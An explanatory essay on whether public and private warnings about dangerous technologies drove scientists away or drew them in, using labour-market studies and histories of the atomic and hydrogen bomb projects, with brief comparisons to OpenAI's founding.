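# Did warnings about dangerous technologies push talent away or pull it in?

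## What it means for a warning to deter or recruit

A warning is a public or private statement that a technology could cause grave harm, intended to change what people do about it. Scientists, officials, campaigners and company founders have all issued such warnings. Most of them hope for caution, but it is hard to say whether they get it, because their audience includes people who might build the technology, and those people react in different ways.

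Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, wanted to put new mutations into a bird flu virus and see whether it spread between ferrets. After years of public alarm about such work, he gave up proposing it. "I stopped dreaming up those kinds of experiments," he told the New York Times in 2023. Concern about AI instead drew Elon Musk into the field. In April 2016 he wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI because AI, like other powerful technologies, was a double-edged sword, and no single company or person should control it.

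### Four effects

Deterrence means that a warning causes people to stay out of a field, leave it or refuse a project. A recruitment effect, or backfire, means that a warning causes people to become builders when they otherwise would not have. A builder is someone whose work advances the dangerous technology, so a person who only studies the risks or guards against them does not count. A composition effect is a change in the kinds of people who work in a field, which can happen even if their number stays the same. Displacement happens when work moves to another country, employer or method instead of stopping.

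Suppose that 100 people would enter a field if there were no warning, and that 30 of them take its danger seriously. A warning then keeps 12 of those 30 away, but 15 people who would otherwise have done something else join because they fear what rivals will do with the technology. The field now has 103 people, 33 of them worried. The warning changed the careers of 27 people, but its effect would look small to anyone who only counted the total, which rose by three.

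Or suppose that the 12 stay away and employers replace them with 12 people who are not worried about the danger. The field still has 100 people, as it would have had without the warning, but the worried share has fallen from 30% to 18%.

| What happens | People in the field | Worried people | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 12 stay away; 15 who fear rivals join | 103 | 33 | 32% |
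| 12 stay away; 12 unworried people replace them | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 12 stay away; nobody replaces them | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| 12 go abroad and do the work there | 88 at home, 100 worldwide | 18 at home, 30 worldwide | 20% at home, 30% worldwide |

The last two rows look identical to anyone who counts within one country. Only the foreign figures can separate deterrence from displacement.

Everything in the table depends on the first row, which shows what would have happened without the warning. Nobody can observe this in a real field. If a field had 80 people last year and has 103 now, the warning may have drawn only 3 of the 23 additional people, because the other 20 might have joined anyway. Some fields will also include people who constantly talk about the danger but would have joined regardless, so the warning did not affect their decision, even if they say it did.

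### How a warning acts on people

Most people who issue warnings expect them to work through conscience, by convincing others that the work is wrong and that they should not do it. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) gives good evidence of how this affects the mix of workers. In Swiss data, industries that survey respondents considered more immoral paid better. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality was associated with hourly wages 14.8% higher in one set of industries, and 7.4% or 9.1% higher in another, depending on who did the rating. Weapons and tobacco firms differ from other employers in many ways that such data cannot capture, so the researchers also created small labour markets in a laboratory.

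In one controlled experiment, participants first played a game in which lying about a die roll earned them more money, at a possible cost to another player and to a UNICEF malaria fund. They then competed for jobs advising a client. In some groups the job was to give honest, harmless advice, and in others it was to falsely recommend the one option that would cost both the client and the fund money. Wages settled higher for the dishonest job. People who were readier to behave badly in the game got more of that work but had no such advantage in the honest market, so the type of job affected who ended up doing it, which is a composition effect.

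A second experiment bears on whether a conscientious person should join a harmful enterprise to improve it from within. Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing one merely passed it to somebody else, and let whoever took the harmful job give something up to reduce the harm. A person who cared only about outcomes should have wanted that job as much as a beneficial one. Morally motivated participants still tended to avoid it, apparently because they did not want to be involved. Unexpectedly, workers in the harmful job chose to reduce the harm more often than workers in the beneficial job chose to increase the benefit, and the researchers have only tentative explanations. A field that loses its worried members may therefore behave somewhat better than you would expect from those who remain, though a laboratory game is weak evidence for predictions about a weapons programme.

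Stigma can deter even people who think the warning is wrong. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking flaky. That can happen to the study of a danger as easily as to the technology, so a lurid warning might leave fewer people to guard against the danger. In the interview study *Public backlash against science communicators*, some participants described colleagues who had withdrawn from contested research topics. Others noticed that the most visible scientists were those willing to put up with sustained hostility, which is another composition effect.

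Fear for their careers can also push scientists away from a topic. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, came under attack in Congress in 2003. Most of them worked on sexual behaviour or drug use. The NIH defended every grant and nobody lost money. Even so, about a quarter of the 82 scientists who answered the survey had dropped or reframed topics, and four had changed jobs or left the country or academic research because of the controversy. About 10% reported that the attack had strengthened their commitment. The case is only an analogy, because the critics called this research wasteful rather than dangerous, and the emboldened scientists were not recruits, since they already worked in the field. But it does show that one controversy can deter some members of a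 group and embolden others. Much of the deterrence needs no formal rule. When Kempner and two co-authors had earlier interviewed 41 scientists, half felt constrained by formal limits and even more by unspoken ones, as CBS News reported.

Formal rules and funding cuts often follow a warning, and they deter people whom the warning never persuaded. Sutton, for example, welcomed oversight and still thought his ferret experiments worth doing, but he found the reviews too long, unpredictable and expensive for a laboratory to survive. The reason people leave affects who remains in the field. Those who leave out of conscience are the worried ones, but those who leave because they cannot withstand the delay may be no more reckless or careful than the people who stay.

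Warnings can also draw people into a field. Some accept the rival argument, that someone worse will build the technology anyway, so it is better to build it first. Sam Altman made this argument to Musk in May 2015, in an email proposing the project that became OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The argument is most persuasive to people who already believe the warning, so a field can grow while its members stay worried. Other people's restraint can also look like an opportunity. After the United States restricted money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, scientists in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*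 (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites those interviews to suggest one possible reason why the work grew abroad.

Fascination is harder to document. People who warn that a technology could wreck the world also advertise its power, and some people like power or hard problems. The darker version is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which "the mere drawing of attention" to especially potent ideas or data increases risk, even if those ideas or data are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and doesn't know which would work best. If experts talk mostly about defending against viral attacks, they show that person that viruses are a promising place to look. Clumsy secrecy can have the same result, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable.

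An attention hazard can occur without a recruitment effect, and the reverse is also possible. A terrorist who picks up a published idea adds to the risk without joining any field, and Altman needed nobody to draw his attention to AI. Bostrom set out only to list the ways in which true information can hurt people. He did not estimate how often each occurs, and he added that one likes to believe research on large risks reduces them on balance. His definition describes a possibility, and historians still have to check case by case whether it happened.

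The last route is money that governments spend to meet the threat. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development announced US$125 million to collect unknown animal viruses around the world and prepare for those that might cause a pandemic. Fears about laboratory leaks then worked against the programme. Two senior Republican senators demanded that the work stop, and in 2023 the agency cancelled it before any fieldwork had begun, according to the NZ Herald reprint. The scientists saw their work as protection against the next pandemic, but Jason Matheny, then at the National Security Council, worried that identifying new viruses would help people who make biological weapons. Whether such a programme recruits people to reduce the danger or add to it therefore depends partly on who is judging.

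### Weighing evidence of motive

Only some of the reasons people give for their choices are true, and letters and emails from the time deserve more trust than later recollection. Between 1961 and 1964, the historian Thomas Kuhn and his colleagues interviewed about 100 people on the birth of quantum theory. They repeatedly asked Niels Bohr about early work on atomic models that his letters suggested he had done. Bohr called the questions silly and denied that he could have done such work, but documents found later proved that he had. *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (Potters, 2026) relates the episode and quotes the interviewers' conclusion that such memory errors were typical. The same witnesses were much more reliable about the social and institutional world they had worked in. An old scientist's memoir may therefore describe the mood of a laboratory fairly well but be unreliable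 about why its author joined.

Having something at stake also distorts memory. In April 2026 Musk, who was suing OpenAI, told a jury that the company's story began when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence of what was on the founders' minds, because he wrote it before the company or the lawsuit existed. But it is evidence only about Altman. Musk replied that night that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation". Documents from the time also differ in reliability. A public announcement that cites a noble motive may also be meant to recruit, and OpenAI's founders discussed by email how to word theirs to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire.

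What people did is stronger evidence than what they said they would do. A quarter of the scientists in Kempner's survey said the controversy had made them more likely to seek funding outside the NIH, yet all but eight of the 82 had already sent the NIH another proposal. Those who called the attack a badge of honour were censoring their own applications like everybody else. But actions rarely reveal motives. Sutton's withdrawal, seen from a distance, could pass for a change of heart, so statements from around the same time are needed to establish why someone acted.

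Each case also needs a stated counterfactual, and the choice can change the answer. The American stem-cell policy of August 2001 illustrates this, although its motive was moral objection to destroying embryos rather than fear of a dangerous technology. It limited federal money to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tracked who cited a core set of early papers on these cells. For comparison, they used papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. American output was 35 to 40% lower than they expected from this comparison. Most of the shortfall occurred in 2001–2003, and the recovery came through elite universities and collaborations with foreign partners.

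Vakili and colleagues studied the same policy by counting publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. The two results differ less than they seem to, because both teams saw an early dip and then a recovery, and a loss that lasts two or three years mostly disappears from a decade's total. The work did become concentrated in states that funded it themselves, especially California, and almost 30% of the American papers had a co-author abroad. One part of the field, the making of new cell lines, shrank in the United States and grew in countries with looser rules. A finding of no overall effect can therefore hide real deterrence in one part of a field and considerable displacement.

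Furman and colleagues could attempt this because the policy came as a surprise, on a known date, and affected one field but not a similar one. Warnings about dangerous technologies seldom meet these conditions. They tend to come when a technology has just started to work, which is when ambitious people would enter the field anyway. Scientific opportunity is therefore the first confounder to suspect, since a single discovery can prompt both the warning and the influx of talent. War is another confounder, because it makes a warning about an enemy's weapon urgent and also makes weapons work the obvious job for a physicist, with or without the warning.

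Funding and pay are harder to classify, because each can be either a rival explanation or part of the warning's own effect. Whether a warning recruited the people a government paid for depends on whether it prompted the spending. The laboratory markets that Schneider and colleagues ran suggest that employers must offer more for work that people regard as immoral. A high salary in a controversial field may therefore be a reason to discount what employees say about their mission, but it may also be high because other people refused the work.

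## Fear of a German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The physicists who first pressed for an atomic bomb did so because they expected colleagues who had stayed in Germany to build one for Hitler. Several of them had fled from him. This is the sort of case where a warning would be most likely to draw people into building the technology it warned about. But a world war began within months, and it would have put most of these physicists to work on weapons of some kind even without a warning about uranium.

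### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped to England from the Nazi persecution of Jews, had been worrying since 1933, when it occurred to him that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make an atom release two neutrons, each of which could do the same to another atom. In this chain reaction, one atom sets off two, those two set off four, and after 80 doublings the total is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had the same idea in February 1939 and calculated that the whole reaction could take less than a microsecond, as he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*.

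Szilard patented the idea and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, it stayed unpublished until 1949. In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists share their dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the response as cool. Leading British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent. They also thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. His warning changed only his own work, since he now devoted himself to finding an element that would sustain the reaction.

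In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, told his worries to Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

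The only other group close to the crucial measurement was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February 1939 that bombs might follow and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing, but added that he was writing only to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and told him that Columbia was working on the same problem, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

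German troops marched into Prague that same month, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's results if most of his colleagues wanted to. Szilard and his friends then tried to extend the agreement. They won promises from a rival group in Washington and from two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. Szilard and his friends proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, and that editors delay printing them.

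Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart, who interviewed Joliot-Curie's collaborator Lew Kowarski, lists the team's reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. The French doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They worried that if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American press release that wrongly suggested the main result was already public. They thought a bomb was many years away, because physicists then imagined it as several tons of natural uranium.

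On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. So a scientific result, not Szilard's alarm, started the programmes he feared.

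Szilard wanted physicists to continue their research but keep quiet about it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* relates that he was running his own experiment on borrowed money. When it showed that neutrons were released, he had "very little doubt" that the world was "headed for grief", but he continued his work.

### Letters to governments

After failing to keep the science from Germany, Szilard tried to get ahead of Germany. He proposed and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which told President Roosevelt about German uranium research and urged an American effort to counter it. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Einstein was chosen partly because Roosevelt knew who he was. Roosevelt responded to the letter by creating a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist.

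The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940, eight months after the letter, Szilard asked it to organise secrecy, and an admiral observing the meeting suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. Szilard had expected money to come easily once he could show that uranium released neutrons, and he later admitted he had been quite mistaken.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, gave the British government a much better reason to act. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and less than 1% uranium-235, a lighter isotope that splits far more easily. In the spring of 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of pure uranium-235. The correct figure is much higher, but still small enough for an aircraft to carry. They warned in their memorandum that Germany might already be working on such a bomb, that no shelter would protect people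 from it, and that the best answer would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. They added that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

A committee of British physicists took up the calculation and in July 1941 reported that a bomb was feasible. Its conclusions went to Washington, and Roosevelt approved a large American effort that October, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. This effort became the Manhattan Project.

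All of these warnings were private. Szilard wrote to a handful of physicists, Einstein to President Roosevelt, and Frisch and Peierls to officials. Their readers could commission a weapon, and few of them were deciding whether to join a field. Students choosing a career in 1940 had no warning to react to, so we can learn very little from the episode about what happens when campaigners alarm the public. Newspapers did print stories about exploding uranium in 1939, but science writers wrote them out of excitement about a discovery. Later private appeals, such as the email in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", are a closer parallel.

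### Silence as a clue

By the summer of 1940 the physicists had imposed the secrecy that Szilard wanted. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and they agreed. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". The German advance through France seems to have persuaded him after a year of Szilard's arguments had failed to.

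Secrecy probably held back the Germans. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any. Szilard asked him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of his group, persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

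The silence also gave a clue to Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In 1942 he looked through recent American, British and German journals, found nothing about fission, and inferred that scientists in those countries had begun secret work. In April he wrote to Stalin, asking him to take up uranium research and complaining that an official had ignored his earlier letters. Bostrom warned that clumsy secrecy can give away information in this way.

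But it is unclear how much Flerov's letter achieved, and spies may have mattered more than journals. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, thought the letter "may have played some role". In November 1942 Stalin summoned four senior scientists, asked them how serious his information about a bomb was, and then ordered a project. According to the website Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

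Open publication would have alerted Soviet scientists too. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov's letter, Maslov (1941) urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, drawing on recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. At least one Soviet physicist also noticed when publication stopped.

### Who joined and who refused

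Refugees raised the alarm because they already knew what to fear. The US government's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the early push for secrecy and government money mainly to a small group of foreign-born physicists. According to the report, American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing.

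Fear of a German bomb drew Rotblat into weapons work despite his objections to it. He saw in early 1939 that a bomb was possible, but tried to put it out of his mind because he did not think a scientist should make weapons of mass destruction. He also worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. The invasion of Poland decided him, and late that year he began experiments in Liverpool. He reasoned that Britain needed the bomb so that nobody would use it, since Hitler would hold back if he expected retaliation. In Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, he explained that once the British knew a bomb was feasible, it was natural to assume that the Germans knew it too.

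Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who had helped Szilard with the cables to Paris, gave several reasons for joining the bomb project. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, quotes his memoir, where he asks how he could have refused to join "the best people in the country" in such an important project, or to help a country that had taken him in. He also feared a Nazi bomb. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, and nobody can tell from a memoir published in 1991 which one decided it.

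Stronger evidence of the German motive comes from *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum written in June 1945 by scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. It called fear of Germany "the compelling reason" for building the weapon so fast. The scientists were arguing against dropping the bomb on Japan, so it suited them to stress Germany, but they were writing for officials who knew the project's history.

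Some people refused to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner had worked out the theory of fission with her nephew, Frisch, after fleeing Berlin. Invited to join the project, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project Lise Meitner* dates this to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which relies on a biography of her, gives 1943 and places her with the British team. She had at least as much reason as Rotblat to fear Hitler, but the prospect of a German bomb did not persuade her to join. The mathematician Norbert Wiener also declined, though his other war work helped make aerial bombing more efficient.

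Isidor Rabi declined to move to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, but he did some consulting for it. He was a leader of the American radar laboratory and thought radar was essential to winning the war. He had also hated bombing since the early 1930s, and his wife did not want to move. Some of his colleagues thought it crazy to take people off radar for such a long shot. Rabi and the colleagues who did go to Los Alamos were choosing between two military projects, and would have spent the war on military work either way.

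### After the German threat disappeared

In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American mission to investigate German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not get one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Houghton's doctoral thesis on scientific intelligence also finds that American intelligence had established this during 1944. This gave anyone who had joined the bomb project only to keep up with Germany a reason to stop.

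Rotblat stopped working on the bomb. By his own account, his doubts began at a dinner in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat because the Soviets were allies, and thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He stayed because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned late in the year that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

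An acquaintance wrote in The New York Review of Books that, as far as he knew, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, also calls him the only one to leave on moral grounds, but she puts his departure after Germany's defeat, which was still more than four months away when he left.

Rotblat's story comes mainly from an essay he published in 1985, and other evidence complicates it. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), a biography by Brown, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than in the essay, but no less noble. James Chadwick, who led the British team, wanted Rotblat in Liverpool because nobody else in England had as much experience with the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of Rotblat's papers contradict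 his account.

Security officers, who had compiled a false dossier accusing Rotblat of spying, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A historian who relied only on records from 1944 might therefore conclude that the German bomb had nothing to do with his departure.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat asks why other scientists did not leave the project. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, since colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He described all of these scientists as a minority with a social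 conscience, and thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Weisskopf's memoir supports the part about curiosity. He wrote that the scientists' early misgivings faded as they became absorbed in their daily tasks, and that when Germany surrendered "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". Rotblat remarked in IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists had never had any idea of using the bomb against Japan. If so, the argument about Japan appeared after they had joined, and gave them a reason to stay once the argument about Germany no longer applied.

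Late 1944 is a poor test of most scientists' motives, however, because most of them had not heard the news about the German project, and Rotblat could not tell them. Franck and colleagues wrote in Chicago in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the war in Europe. Germany's surrender in May 1945 is a fairer test because everybody heard about it. Even then, according to Bridger, nobody except Rotblat objected to further research on the bomb. The first bomb test was only about ten weeks away, so it was easier to go on than to leave.

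The Chicago scientists instead argued about the bomb's use. The seven members of the Franck committee proposed demonstrating it in the desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin any chance of international control. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and three other senior scientists rejected the proposal.

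Szilard, one of the seven, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed this first version (reproduced in Szilard, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He softened it to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), opposed an attack unless Japan had seen the peace terms in detail and refused them. It had 70 signatures, including his own. About a dozen of the signers worked in biology or health rather than on the weapon.

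The petition did better at Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, where the microbiologist Howard Gest signed it, as he recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) puts the total number of signatures on all versions at between 65 and 150. Military officers stopped the petition's circulation at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Groves held the petition back until August, so Truman never saw it.

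A poll suggests how the silent majority at Chicago felt. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave 150 of them five choices that July:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
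| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Although their original reason for the work had gone, only 19 of the 150 scientists polled wanted to rule out military use. Most wanted conditions on how the bomb was used. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous because it could mean an attack on a real target. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, points out that the project had gradually changed from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use, so scientists such as Szilard could turn against the bomb's use without having changed their minds.

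According to the Nuclear Museum, few signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others objected to the work. If so, the government's distrust helped change the makeup of the weapons workforce by removing people who had publicly worried about the bomb.

### The warning or the war?

An editor's note on Szilard in *To Stalin* credits his approach to Roosevelt with the mobilisation that led to the atomic bomb, which is the strongest claim made for the warning. That is hard to reconcile with the inactivity of the Briggs committee. Without the Einstein letter, the calculation by Frisch and Peierls would probably still have reached Washington through the British. How much it would have mattered without their fear of Germany is harder to guess, because the same few pages contained both the physics and the warning. The physics was indispensable,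 since fear alone would not have produced a bomb that needed tons of uranium. But fear made the two refugees send their result to a government, and it helped make officials treat an uncertain idea as urgent.

The war explains most of the recruitment that followed. The government was already paying scientists to work on weapons, and many who moved to the bomb came from other military projects. Groves also restricted what each employee could know, so many had no idea they were making a bomb and could not have been recruited by any warning. Even the petition's signers included two from the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit that supplied the project with technically trained soldiers.

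The best evidence that the warnings drew people in concerns a few physicists, many of them refugees, between 1939 and 1941. Rotblat is the clearest example, because he had at first tried to put the bomb out of his mind. These physicists' work probably sped up the bomb's development, perhaps enough for it to be ready before the war ended, though no one can say by how much.

Germany's bomb programme was weaker than Allied scientists feared. Popp, de Klerk and Reed compared Germany's resources with those of the Manhattan Project and concluded that a uranium bomb was out of its reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible if the Germans had started an aggressive, coordinated effort by about the middle of 1940, but they did not. By the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Los Alamos opened in 1943, so the scientists who moved there to beat the Germans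 did so after Germany had given up on the bomb.

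## Scientists' opposition and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1954

Before August 1945, physicists who feared the atomic bomb wrote about it in secret letters and memoranda. After Hiroshima they campaigned in public, so students choosing a career could now hear their warnings. They lobbied Congress for international control of atomic energy, formed a federation and started a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1947 Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin".

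A young person who heard the scientists' warnings had to decide both whether to become a physicist and whether to build weapons, and could enter physics while refusing weapons work.

### The physics boom

The number of physics doctorates awarded in the United States grew rapidly after the war, despite public alarm. The historian Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that the number awarded each year doubled about every 13 years between 1890 and 1941. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, more than a tenfold rise in six years. By the mid-1950s American universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had awarded between 1861 and 1929.

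The rise looks more dramatic than it was because the war had interrupted graduate study, so 1945 was a very low starting point. Other subjects also started low, which makes them a better comparison. Physics grew nearly twice as fast as chemistry but only 12% faster than engineering and psychology, and Hiroshima is unlikely to have drawn many people into psychology. Much of the growth therefore happened across universities as a whole. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped bring more than two million of them into higher education.

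Kaiser compares the rest of the boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm attracts money and the money seems to justify the enthusiasm. His favourite example is a careful mid-1950s study of Soviet education by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard. Journalists and officials took from it the claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. DeWitt's figures supported that ratio only by counting engineering, agriculture and health and leaving out science and mathematics. In physics, the Americans were ahead by two to one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, repeated the claim to journalists without knowing where it came from. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the country was producing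 only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

People did go into physics for fear of falling behind a rival, but nobody involved was warning that physics was dangerous. Military agencies also supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). The boom collapsed when defence and education budgets shrank around 1970 and graduate students lost their exemption from the draft. Physics doctorates fell by 47% between their peak in 1971 and 1980, compared with 8% for doctorates in all fields.

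Figures from other countries support the same conclusion. Britain and Canada had a burst of new physicists just after the war, but their growth soon slowed to the pace of other subjects. The Soviet Union was most like the United States, and its number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same rate for a quarter of a century. Soviet scientists were not free to campaign against the bomb, so the American campaign is unlikely to have driven American growth or slowed it much. Some students may well have found the bomb's power fascinating, but counts of doctorates cannot separate them from those who came for the fellowships.

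### Leaving the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, by contrast, shrank from about 3,000 people at the end of the war to about 1,000 in 1946. Its new director, Norris Bradbury, concentrated on improving fission bombs. Edward Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy by fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. He called the state of the laboratory "catastrophic" and took a professorship in Chicago.

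Most of the people in this exodus had come for the war and went home when it ended, often to university posts that were waiting for them, so conscience does not explain their leaving. The laboratory had no settled future until the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took it over in January 1947. Some people were still happy to come. The scientist whose memoir appears in Los Alamos Science's *People of the Hill* (2003) arrived with his new wife that March and remembered it as a golden time.

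Norbert Wiener made the best-known refusal of these years. A researcher at an aircraft company developing missiles asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947, writing that he would not publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. In an earlier letter that Bridger quotes, he described himself as recovering from "an acute attack of conscience" since the atomic bomb fell. Wiener turned to less military subjects, as Szilard did when he moved into biology. Bridger counts only a handful of scientists who changed fields in this way, and says that most physicists and chemists rejected the idea. Wiener had not built bombs, so his refusal had very little effect on the weapons laboratories.

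By 1950 the reluctance was more widespread, though milder. Kenneth Ford, who joined the hydrogen bomb project that year at age 24, recalls in an account published by the National Security Archive that very few of the physicists older than him wanted to return to "war work". Some felt that they had done their bit, some thought teaching and research more important, and others considered a hydrogen bomb either unimportant or odious. Only those who found it odious fit the definition of deterrence, and Ford does not say how many there were.

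The boom and the shortage could coexist because the military paid for basic research as well as weapons work. A professor could study subatomic particles with Navy funding and never work at Los Alamos.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and three Berkeley scientists, Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Wendell Latimer, then began pressing for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, known at the time as the "Super". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Alvarez later testified he had feared waking up to headlines about a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

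The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) called for more study of how to expand the production of bomb material, for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, and for reactors whose uses would include boosting fission bombs. But no member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super.

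Some of the objections were technical. The design relied on a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a still heavier and much scarcer form. Only a full test could show whether it worked. Even so, the committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The moral objections arose from the bomb's potential power. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. A bomb small enough to carry by air might still be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and its only sensible targets would be cities.

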